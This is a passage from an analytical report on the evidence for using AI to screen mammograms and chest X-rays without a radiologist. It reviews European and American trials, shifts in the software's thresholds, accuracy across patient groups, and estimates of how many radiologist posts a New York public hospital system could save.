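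The last stage concerned interval cancers, the outcome the trial was designed to test. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had set a margin of 20 percent higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test.

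Much of the coverage claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent. The trial's non-inferiority result shows that AI-supported reading is unlikely to cause many more interval cancers, but doesn't establish whether it prevents any. The same caution applies to the lower number of aggressive interval cancers (43 with AI and 59 without), which Gommers and colleagues offer only as a description of the data.

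Sensitivity was clearly better with AI, at 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The counts behind the sensitivity figures complicate the picture:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

The two groups were almost the same size, and random assignment should have given them about the same number of women with cancer. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in their group over the next two years. Ordinary screening might have caught many of the others at the next visit, in which case the women gained from an earlier diagnosis. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman if nobody had found them. Chance may also account for part of the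 difference. As Sánchez points out, MASAI's published analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The team plans to study later screening rounds.

Jessie Gommers, the first author, told the press that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still had to read each mammogram. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who did not work on the trial, also describes the AI as support for radiologists, not a substitute. Both are right about what MASAI tested. But because a radiologist read every mammogram, the results provide no evidence for or against Katz's plan to have some read without one.

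MASAI shows that a European programme can safely drop one of its two readers for most women. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and used one type of mammography machine, so results might differ elsewhere.

### PRAIM and the mammograms tagged normal

PRAIM was the largest of the four studies, and it was not randomized. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI software from the Berlin company Vara. Some of Vara's staff were on the research team.

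The software helped in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the list from which radiologists picked their next case. It also provided a safety net for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist was about to call one of these normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The safety net alone led to 204 cancer diagnoses among 260,739 women in the AI group.

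Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6 percent more than the 5.7 found without it. They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

These figures depend on a statistical correction. Radiologists could see the normal tag before they chose which software to use. Some read the examinations tagged normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual software, which was better suited to difficult cases, for the rest. As a result, the group without AI contained a disproportionate number of suspicious mammograms. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without.

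Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behavior and changed their analysis plan because of it. The new method gave the most weight to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The researchers tested it on a comparison in which AI could not have made a difference, and it correctly showed almost none. The correction seems sound, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

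#### A scenario in which nobody reads them

The PRAIM data most useful for judging Katz's plan concern the 262,055 examinations, 56.7 percent of the total, that the AI tagged normal. Radiologists read all of them and found 45 cancers, fewer than 2 per 10,000 examinations. They recalled 3,067 women, or 68 for each cancer found.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations in the AI group. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, almost the same as the actual increase of 17.6 percent. Recalls would have been 15 percent lower. On these numbers, radiologists could have skipped more than half of the examinations and still found almost as many cancers.

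The result supports Katz, but there are reasons to think that more cancers would be missed than it suggests. Radiologists who see a normal tag may look less carefully. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, while in the other group they found 25 among only 107,164. The difference may come from the way radiologists chose their cases, or partly from chance, but it is also consistent with the tag making them less careful. Radiologists who saw the tag may therefore have missed some cancers that they would have caught without it. The study's follow-up was also too short to count interval cancers.

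In the AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Skipping those tagged normal would have removed 59 percent of the group's examinations but only about 46 percent of the reading time. Trials usually measure workload by counting readings, so AITIC's saving of 63.6 percent probably overstates the time radiologists would save.

#### The kinds of cancer that AI adds

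More than half of the additional cancers detected in PRAIM were early ones still confined to the milk ducts. The detection rate for these early cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding breast tissue, rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. In AITIC, detection rose by 35 percent for the early cancers and 10 percent for invasive ones.

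Doctors can't reliably tell which early cancers will become dangerous, so they usually treat them. Finding more of them saves some women from worse disease later but puts others through treatment they never needed. This makes it harder to weigh the cancers a filter misses against those that AI helps to find. If the AI strategy in AITIC missed 24 cancers and found 54 others, the women as a group were better off only if enough of the 54 would have become dangerous. The additional cancers in AITIC tended to be small and had often not reached the lymph nodes, which could mean that the AI caught dangerous cancers early or that it found many harmless ones.

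### ScreenTrustCAD and the trials still running

The ScreenTrustCAD team published its main results in 2023, before those of PRAIM and AITIC. The study ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022 and mainly tested whether AI could replace one of two readers. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, found that one radiologist and the AI detected 261 cancers among 55,581 women, while two radiologists detected 250.

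The researchers also counted the cancers the AI would have found as the only reader. It flagged 246, four fewer than two radiologists did, a difference well within the study's 15 percent margin. The two radiologists recalled 1,629 women, while the AI alone would have recalled 861, according to Healthcare in Europe.

Radiologists, not the AI, decided whom to recall, so these figures do not show that the hospital could have done without them. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) describes the consensus discussions in which they made these decisions. What the study calls single reading by AI therefore combined an AI that flagged mammograms with a group of doctors who judged them. This is closer to Katz's plan than the label suggests, although a New York hospital might leave the decision to one radiologist.

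The AI and the radiologists also missed different cancers. The AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had missed, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had missed. Although the totals were nearly equal, AI-only reading would have left some women better off and others worse off. The study counted only cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram, so it did not include interval cancers.

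After the trial, the hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI. Karin Dembrower, a senior breast radiologist there, told Imaging Technology News (2024) that the wait for a clinical mammogram had fallen from five or six weeks to nothing, and that radiologists no longer worked overtime on evenings and weekends. This is one hospital's account of its own change, but it shows how time saved on reading could give women quicker access to care. Katz hoped for this but didn't explain how it would happen.

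Larger trials are under way. In the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, about 140,000 women in the first part and 40,000 in the second will have either ordinary double reading or reading by AI with one or two radiologists. At least one radiologist will read every mammogram, so the trial will not test AI reading on its own. In November 2026, England launched a three-year trial of AI-assisted screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

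*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that AI works well as a second reader but that the evidence for using it as an autonomous replacement "has not been produced". AITIC and the final MASAI results came out in 2026, too late for the review. AITIC weakens the conclusion about autonomous replacement because it provides direct evidence about clearing mammograms without a radiologist. It doesn't overturn that conclusion, because radiologists were checking those mammograms throughout.

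### Suhail's prediction of "patient harm and death"

Mohammed Suhail, the San Diego radiologist, said that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He also told Radiology Business that AI companies were "nowhere near capable of providing patient care".

Suhail is right that some women would be harmed. If a hospital system used the AITIC strategy on 100,000 women, the AI would clear about 35 women whose cancers two radiologists would have found. Each would get a letter saying her mammogram was normal, and some would have a worse outcome because of the delayed diagnosis.

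But reading without AI harms women in the same way. The two radiologists in AITIC missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, or about 170 per 100,000 women. Anyone who counts the first group as victims of AI should count these women as victims of reading without it. Suhail could reply that hospitals can give radiologists AI and still have them read everything, which is a good argument for assisted reading but differs from the one he made.

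The trials don't support the prediction of immediate deaths. A woman whose cancer the AI misses may not be diagnosed until she finds a lump months later or has her next screening. The delay can be fatal, but death would usually come years later. None of these trials has reported whether AI changes the number of deaths from breast cancer.

Suhail may have been thinking of more than mammograms, since Katz also mentioned other X-rays. His warning is more plausible for emergencies, where a patient can die within hours if an AI overlooks bleeding on a brain scan. Trials of breast screening don't show how safe AI would be in emergencies, so they can't justify replacing radiologists across a hospital.

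Even for mammograms, the trials don't show how a hospital would catch some failures under Katz's plan. In all four, radiologists looked at every woman's images, so they could notice a blurred picture, a badly positioned breast, or strange decisions by the AI after a change of machine or software. If no radiologist sees most of the images, the hospital needs another way to catch such failures. Elías-Cabot and colleagues recommend automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before anyone adopts their strategy, Radiology Business reported.

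To close this gap, a very large trial would have to assign women at random, leave the AI-cleared mammograms unread in one group, and count interval cancers for about two years. In AITIC, the AI cleared 11 cancers, or 0.35 per 1,000 women. If all of them became interval cancers, they would add about a fifth to the Swedish rate of 1.76 per 1,000, not counting any reduction from the AI's help with the other mammograms. MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, could not reliably have detected a change of that size.

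## Whether the results would hold in New York

The European trials compared AI with two radiologists reading each mammogram. New York hospitals use one, so the standard there is easier to meet. Data from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) give an idea of how much the second reader adds. The first reader alone would have found 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 5.5 percent of the women, according to Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The full process, with a second reader and a discussion of disputed cases, found 8.0 per 1,000 and recalled 4.0 percent.

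New York would have less human review of the examinations the AI flags. In AITIC, two radiologists read each one, whereas in New York one radiologist would decide.

### Differences between New York and the trial sites

American radiologists recall a far higher share of women than European radiologists do. Johns Hopkins recalled 12.8 percent, compared with 4.8 percent under standard reading in Córdoba. A filter could therefore spare more women needless tests in New York than in Spain.

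The NHS also screens less often, inviting women every three years, while many American women have a mammogram every year. If the AI cleared a cancer one year, it would have another chance to flag it the next, when the cancer would probably be larger. In the UCLA study, the cancers that the AI missed tended to be small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports the researchers' conclusion that radiologists could probably trust a low-risk result when women are screened every year. This reasoning only applies to women who come back, and in fiscal 2025 about a fifth of the eligible women in the New York system's clinics had gone more than two years without a mammogram.

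More than 90 percent of certified American mammography facilities had tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, in 2024, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), a study from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York City. MASAI used 2D mammograms. A tomosynthesis examination takes about twice as long to read, so a hospital would save more time on each one the AI cleared. It might also miss more cancers, since nine of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared in Córdoba were in tomosynthesis examinations. New York's public system is still updating its machines, and NYC Health + Hospitals (2026) announced a new 3D machine for its Sydenham clinic in April.

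Many of the system's patients probably arrive without earlier mammograms, because they have recently immigrated, changed hospitals or gone without care. The City of New York reports that 140,222 people belonged in fiscal 2025 to NYC Care, the system's programme for New Yorkers who do not qualify for insurance or cannot afford it.

Missing earlier images would hurt the AI's performance less than the radiologist's, because Google's system, which Kelly and colleagues tested, scores only the current images. Among women at their first NHS screening, it would have recalled 7.1 percent and found 10.0 cancers per 1,000, while the first reader recalled 11.8 percent and found 9.2. The difference in cancers found could be due to chance, but the difference in recalls is too large for that. At later screenings, when readers had earlier images, the AI would have recalled more women than they did.

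Under Katz's plan, however, a radiologist would still judge the flagged examinations. The Norwegian reviewers described above rated 93 percent of false alarms as normal when they had earlier images, but only 58 percent when they didn't. New York could therefore recall more of its flagged women than a European programme using the same software.

### What happened when the software moved to new hospitals

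Kelly and colleagues first ran Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from the five NHS services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first reader. Its specificity was 94.3 percent, slightly below the reader's 95.2 percent. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that doctors found over the next 39 months, including those found at the next screening. Many of these cancers would have been invisible on the original images.

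The AI flagged 91.3 percent of the cancers that the NHS found at screening, so it would have cleared about one in 11 of the cancers that people caught. The researchers had chosen the AI's threshold for deciding whom to recall, and a hospital using the AI as a filter would set it lower.

They then connected the system to 12 London screening sites, run by two of the services, in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI scored new mammograms but had no influence on anyone's care. The researchers had set the thresholds using mammograms from about 2016, and the AI immediately flagged far more women than they had planned. They raised the thresholds after about two weeks.

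| Share of women flagged for recall | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The aim was to keep the AI within 2 percentage points of the first reader. Service 1 achieved this after the change, but service 2 did not.

The AI still ranked cancers above normal examinations as well as it had on the old mammograms, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer suited them. New equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9 percent of examinations from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3 percent from its predecessor. The mix of women also changed from week to week, and the human readers had become more selective since 2016.

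If a filter's scores rise, as they did in London, radiologists get more examinations to read and the hospital loses some of its savings. If scores fall, the AI clears more women who have cancer. The hospital would notice the lighter workload long before it noticed the missed cancers. The London test included 9,266 women, and screening found cancer in only 73 of them.

American hospitals have had the same problem. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier American study in which researchers chose a threshold meant to flag 14 percent of women, but it flagged 29 percent in use.

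#### GEMINI and the examinations the AI did not read

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, Scotland, used an AI product called Mia to look for cancers that two human readers had missed. All 10,889 women in the study had ordinary double reading. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI flagged 1,345 examinations that the readers had considered normal. Human reviewers looked again and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. Nearly two-thirds of the second looks took 30 seconds or less.

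The researchers also simulated ways of saving labor. Their main plan combined the second looks with AI as the second reader for many normal examinations. It would have reduced readings by up to 31 percent, with at least one person still reading every examination.

The AI did not read 1,260 examinations, or 10.4 percent, because they fell outside its intended use. In another NHS study, Google's system excluded 8.7 percent, for reasons that included breast implants and not having exactly the four standard pictures. A hospital has to send all these examinations to a radiologist. If an AI could not read one in ten examinations and cleared 61 percent of the rest, the share at Johns Hopkins, it would clear about 55 percent of the total.

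An IT fault in Aberdeen kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. Old software ended the session whenever the person taking the mammograms had been inactive for 30 minutes. These women came to no harm because two people read their mammograms anyway. In a hospital that relied on the AI, staff would have to notice the missing examinations and make sure nobody had mistaken a missing result for a normal one.

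Mia's manufacturer recommended resetting the thresholds before the study, but the hospital lacked the time and the approvals. It used thresholds from its own older data, and the AI flagged 14.6 percent of examinations, up from 13.0 percent in the earlier test. The hospital also postponed changes to its mammography machines to avoid affecting the scores. A system with 11 hospitals and dozens of clinics could hardly postpone such changes for long.

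#### When radiologists overrule the AI

The AI can increase the number of cancers diagnosed among flagged women only if radiologists act on its warnings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, with 22 NHS readers and mammograms from 45,602 women. They compared a process in which two people had read each examination with one in which a person and Google's AI had read it. In both, pairs of readers then settled the disputed cases.

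Before these discussions, the person and the AI had together flagged 32.4 percent of the later interval cancers. Afterwards, only 8.8 percent were still marked for recall, not much more than the 5.9 percent with two human readers. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within about three years.

The readers often had good reasons for rejecting the AI's finds. Among the 84 women for whom the researchers knew the position of the cancer, the AI failed to mark the right place in 36, although its warning was correct. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, which often persuaded the readers that nothing had changed. A radiologist in New York would face the same kind of decision alone, and might reject fewer of the AI's finds because there were no earlier images to compare. Rejecting fewer would catch some cancers sooner and cause more false alarms.

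### Accuracy by age, race and breast density

The NHS results are fairly reassuring about differences between groups of patients. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic gap by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. (Dense breasts have more glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram and can hide a cancer.) For two groups, the figures were too uncertain to rule out that the AI's sensitivity was more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's. These were women from the most deprived tenth of neighborhoods, for whom the AI's measured sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's, and women of mixed ethnicity, among whom there were only 21 cancers.

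A larger study reached a similar conclusion with different software. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covered 306,839 British mammograms and used AI as the second reader. Cancer detection was no worse than with two human readers in any age, breast density or ethnic group. On its own, the AI flagged 41.2 percent of interval cancers. The share ranged from 33.3 to 46.8 percent across the groups and was highest in dense breasts.

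In both studies, the NHS process paired the AI with people. For autonomous reading, it is more useful to know how many cancers the AI misses in each group, and the best local evidence on this is limited. At Mount Sinai, researchers checked the AI's scores for 202 women who had biopsies, of whom 17 percent were Black, 20 percent Hispanic and 13 percent Asian. The AI had rated two of 39 cancers as low risk, though a newer version of the software flagged one of the two. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy by age, race or breast density, but with 39 cancers divided among several groups, they could have missed even a large difference. They also included only women whose scans radiologists had already found suspicious.

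Kelly and colleagues estimate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. They also left out women without a later normal screening, because they could not confirm that these women were free of cancer. The women left out may include some who find it hardest to attend screenings, and New York's public hospitals treat many such patients.

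A more practical problem is that the NHS studies covered women aged 50 to 70, whereas American hospitals also screen many women in their forties. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems and found all of them significantly less accurate for women aged 40 to 49 than for women over 70. Thresholds set using only women in their forties raised the false-positive rate by 130 to 232 percent when applied to all ages, while thresholds based on women aged 70 to 74 reduced detection by 2 to 9 percent. A hospital with an unusual mix of ages therefore can't safely copy another hospital's thresholds.

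False alarms are also spread unevenly. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) describes a study of nearly 3,000 American women who had tomosynthesis, in which dense breasts were 33 percent less common among the AI's false alarms than among the radiologists'. Letting AI make the first decision would change which women return for needless tests as well as how many.

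### American tests of AI as a filter

American researchers have used old mammograms to work out what a filter would have missed. Besides the Johns Hopkins figures, the table includes the UCLA tomosynthesis results and a new analysis from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Examinations | Share cleared | Cancers among those cleared |
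|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, tomosynthesis | 24,520 | 61.3% | 4.7% of those radiologists found |
| UCLA, tomosynthesis | 4,824 | 68.1% | 10.8% of all cancers |
| UCLA, 2D | 26,693 | 58.2% | 6.0% of all cancers |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2D | 114,229 | 36% | 4.2% of those radiologists found |
| | | 75% | 19.7% of those radiologists found |

At UCLA, the filter would have cleared more examinations and a larger share of cancers with tomosynthesis than with 2D images. This fits the pattern in Córdoba, but 4,824 examinations would normally include only about 35 cancers, so one or two cases could noticeably change that share. The eight cancers at Johns Hopkins are compatible with a true average of about 3 to 16.

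Bernstein and colleagues used mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). If the filter had cleared 75 percent of them, it would have missed 141 cancers that radiologists had found and prevented 5,803 false alarms. If it had cleared 36 percent, it would have missed 30 of those cancers and prevented 2,444 false alarms. For each cancer missed, 41 women would have been spared a needless recall at the 75 percent setting, and 81 at the 36 percent setting.

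These results look worse for Katz than those from Johns Hopkins, partly because of the software. The researchers used Mirai, a free program that estimates a woman's risk of cancer over the next year. Mirai accepts only 2D images, while the radiologists also had tomosynthesis for some of the women. Commercial products designed to find cancers may well do better as filters.

The study's more hopeful finding is that a hospital could clear 36 percent of examinations without missing more cancers overall. This assumes that radiologists reading the remaining examinations would catch 30 percent of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in them, or about 39 cancers, which would make up for the 30 lost. Bernstein and colleagues chose 30 percent as an illustration and state that nobody knows the true rate. An improvement of this size would raise total detection by about 5 percent, close to the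 small and statistically uncertain rise at Johns Hopkins after its radiologists began using AI.

Other American studies have found larger gains from assisted reading. ASSURE tested a DeepHealth workflow on tomosynthesis and found 21.6 percent more cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate by 20%*. RadNet, a chain of imaging centers, owns DeepHealth and so has an interest in the result. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that in a study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations, AI assistance also raised detection, including in dense breasts, without increasing recalls. If these gains are real, autonomous reading has to meet a higher standard.

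### A safety-net hospital that used AI to shorten the wait

The American study whose patients most resemble Katz's used AI to decide which women should be seen first. Chung and colleagues ran Mirai on 4,145 screening mammograms at an urban safety-net hospital with many publicly insured and uninsured patients. They set it to flag the 10 percent of women at highest risk, and it flagged 12.7 percent. On certain days, the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further tests on the same visit. One hundred women accepted, and the researchers compared them with flagged women who came on other days.

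| Median time from the mammogram | Fast track | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Further tests completed | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| Biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

For women who turned out to have cancer, the median time to biopsy fell from 74 days to about 6, though there were only six such women in the fast-track group and ten in the other. Waiting times for everyone else did not change significantly.

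Even on ordinary days, the typical flagged woman had her result within a few hours, then waited five weeks for the next tests. An AI that cleared normal mammograms would have shortened the wait for results, which was already short. It could still improve access, as Katz hopes, if the hospital used the radiologists' saved time for follow-up appointments, or if fewer false alarms left more of those appointments free. Of the 532 women recalled during the study, 58 did not complete their tests, so a correct reading alone was not enough for them.

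The study also suggests that radiologists changed their behavior in a way that simulations leave out. They recalled 31.0 percent of the fast-track women, compared with 21.5 percent of the flagged women on other days. They knew that the fast-track women were at high risk and still in the building.

Mirai's usefulness for fast-tracking doesn't make it safe for clearing women. Of the 25 cancers that screening found, 17 were in women Mirai had flagged and eight were in women it had not. In the smaller tomosynthesis study mentioned earlier, the highest-scoring 2 percent of examinations contained half the screen-detected cancers, according to AuntMinnie. That is impressive for choosing whom to see today, but the other half were among the remaining 98 percent. A woman with a low score only waits longer for a radiologist when AI is used to set priorities, but under autonomous reading no radiologist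 would read her examination.

### PRISM and the result New York needs

The largest American trial, PRISM, aims to include 400,000 screening examinations, nearly all of them tomosynthesis, at six health systems in California, Washington, Wisconsin, Massachusetts and Florida. A computer randomly decides whether a radiologist reads each examination with or without Transpara, according to UC San Diego's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance*. Radiologists learn which only when they open the images, so they can't choose the easy cases the way radiologists did in Germany's PRAIM study.

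The PRISM trial's main outcomes are recalls and cancers found. The researchers will also use cancer registries to count interval cancers, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Hannah Milch, who leads the trial at UCLA, explains the trial's purpose by citing computer-aided detection, an older technology that also marked suspicious spots. By 2016, more than 90 percent of American imaging centers used it, although large studies had found that it increased recalls and made readings less accurate.

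PRISM began in October 2025 and is still enrolling. Its main results are due in March 2028 and the trial is due to finish in March 2030, according to the registry entry reproduced in AI Analytics' *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. By then, hospitals may be using newer software.

PRISM tests assisted reading, because a radiologist will read every mammogram. It could still produce valuable evidence about Katz's plan, because the researchers could count the cancers radiologists find in examinations the AI rated low risk. At the Johns Hopkins rate, the 200,000 examinations read with AI would include about 65 such cancers instead of eight. That would allow a much firmer estimate, and perhaps some comparisons between groups of women.

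For a New York hospital, the most decisive evidence would be the interval cancer rate in a randomised trial comparing AI that reads mammograms alone with AI that assists a radiologist. The trial should take place in American hospitals that use tomosynthesis and have one radiologist read each mammogram. It should include some hospitals like Katz's, where women miss appointments and earlier images are often unavailable, because a missed cancer does more harm if the woman's next mammogram is three years away.

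NYC Health + Hospitals could find out much sooner by running the software on its own stored mammograms and matching them with the state cancer registry, as the UCLA researchers did. That would show how many cancers its radiologists caught that the AI would have cleared. The hospitals would then need to check the threshold on new examinations from each type of machine they use. None of this would put patients at risk or require a change in the rules, because radiologists would still read every mammogram.

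## How many radiologists could be replaced

Even an AI that made no mistakes would save only the time radiologists now spend on the examinations it clears. How many radiologists it could replace depends on how much of their work is screening mammograms and whether AI could also clear X-rays, Katz's second example.

### How radiologists divide their work

*Changes in Diagnostic Radiologist's Modality Case Mix From 2013 to 2020* (Khurana and Sharpe, 2024) analysed the outpatient claims that 32,144 radiologists sent in 2020 to Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. It measured their work in the units Medicare uses to pay doctors, which are meant to reflect the time, skill and effort an examination takes. The middle column gives the paper's averages. The last column is the author's own adaptation for the estimate below.

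| Type of work | Average share of work units among radiologists who do it | Assumed share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 48% | 34% |
| X-rays, probably including mammograms | 31% | 22% |
| MRI | 21% | 15% |
| Procedures | 18% | 12% |
| Ultrasound | 10% | 7% |
| Consultation, teaching and meetings | not counted | 10% |

The middle column adds up to 128 percent because each average leaves out radiologists who do none of that work. The last column scales these figures down to total 90 percent, leaving a tenth of the time for advising other doctors, teaching and meetings, which earn few or no work units. Khurana and Sharpe have no separate category for mammograms, so they probably counted them with X-rays.

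These data cover only a small part of what radiologists do, about 1,850 work units per radiologist. The typical full-time radiologist produces nearly 10,500 a year, according to RadioGyan's *Radiology RVU Calculator*. The data leave out emergency patients, hospital inpatients and most women under 65. A public hospital with a busy emergency department may do more CT scans and X-rays than the table suggests, and a clinic that specialises in breast imaging does far more mammograms.

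Few radiologists have the average mix of work. In 2023, half of radiologists did no interventional work (procedures guided by imaging), up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). A radiologist who mostly reads screening mammograms would lose much more work to a filter than one who mostly does biopsies, and could not simply take over the other's job.

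Radiologists also don't read every image. In 2022, other doctors interpreted 23.4 percent of X-rays and 66.1 percent of ultrasounds, but only 2.7 percent of CT scans, for patients in traditional Medicare, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Non-Radiologists Interpreting 28 Percent of Imaging for Medicare Patients*. If AI cleared an X-ray that an orthopedic surgeon would have read, it wouldn't save a radiologist any time.

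### Posts freed by clearing mammograms

The following estimate is the author's own. It multiplies the share of radiologists' time spent on a type of examination by the share of that time the AI would save.

A hypothetical department has 100 full-time radiologists, who spend 22 percent of their time on X-rays and mammograms. The AI at Johns Hopkins put 61 percent of examinations in its low-risk group, but normal mammograms are quicker to read than suspicious ones. In Germany's PRAIM study, skipping 59 percent of the examinations would have saved 46 percent of the reading time. A filter might therefore save about half the time spent on screening mammograms. If screening mammograms take up 8 of the 22 percentage points and X-rays the other 14, that would save 4 percent of the radiologists' time, or 4 posts. If the time fell by 63.6 percent instead, matching AITIC's cut in readings, the saving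 would be 5 posts.

The 8 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If screening mammograms took 4 percent of radiologists' time, the filter would free 2 posts, and at 15 percent it would free 7 or 8.

Counting minutes gives a rough check. The German radiologists averaged about 50 seconds per mammogram, and tomosynthesis takes about twice as long. At 100 seconds each, 100,000 examinations need about 2,800 hours of reading a year, and a filter that cleared 61 percent of them would save about 1,300 hours. At the Johns Hopkins rate, it would also prevent about 5,200 recalls. If each recall takes a radiologist 15 minutes, that saves another 1,300 hours.

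Together, the two savings equal about one and a half full-time posts per 100,000 women screened, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. American radiologists, who read alone, may take longer over each mammogram. If they take twice as long, the filter would free a little over two posts per 100,000 women. To free four, the hypothetical department would have to screen roughly 180,000 to 280,000 women a year, which is a lot for 100 radiologists who also have other work. The estimate of four posts may therefore be too high.

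### AI that clears chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it became the first product to receive European certification for this use.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such systems. The table shows seven of them, with the last two columns calculated from the review's counts. The Danish study tested ChestLink.

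| Study | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, general population | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| South Korea, health checks | 5,887 | 42.9% | 7 | 2.8% |
| Singapore, hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 50 | 2.4% |
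| United Kingdom, hospitals | 3,887 | 15.0% | 22 | 0.4% |
| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 77 | 0.9% |

The first three systems have almost the same error rate among the X-rays they cleared, but the Indian one missed a third of all abnormal images. It cleared nearly everything, and its normal results were still almost always right because so few of the people whose X-rays it read had anything wrong.

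The systems cleared far more X-rays of people having routine checks than of hospital patients. Many hospital patients are old or ill, and their X-rays show scars, enlarged hearts or changes after surgery. In a Danish study of 1,529 X-rays, ChestLink cleared only 130. It missed only 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but those 10 made up nearly 8 percent of the X-rays it cleared. Some of the missed abnormalities may have been too minor to affect treatment.

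Vasilev and colleagues give higher figures for some hospitals, including 28 percent for Denmark and 53 percent for a Dutch study, but both are the share of normal X-rays that AI cleared. The Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, reports that AI could identify about half of the normal X-rays and so reduce chest X-ray reporting by 15 percent. Earlier studies had found reductions of 8 to 17 percent.

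The review concludes that these systems are ready for clinical practice, but the evidence is uneven. The review rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias, and only two followed X-rays as they came in. The larger of those two was the reviewers' own study in Moscow. It reported no false alarms among more than 260,000 flagged X-rays, which is hard to believe and may mean that the researchers treated every flagged X-ray as abnormal.

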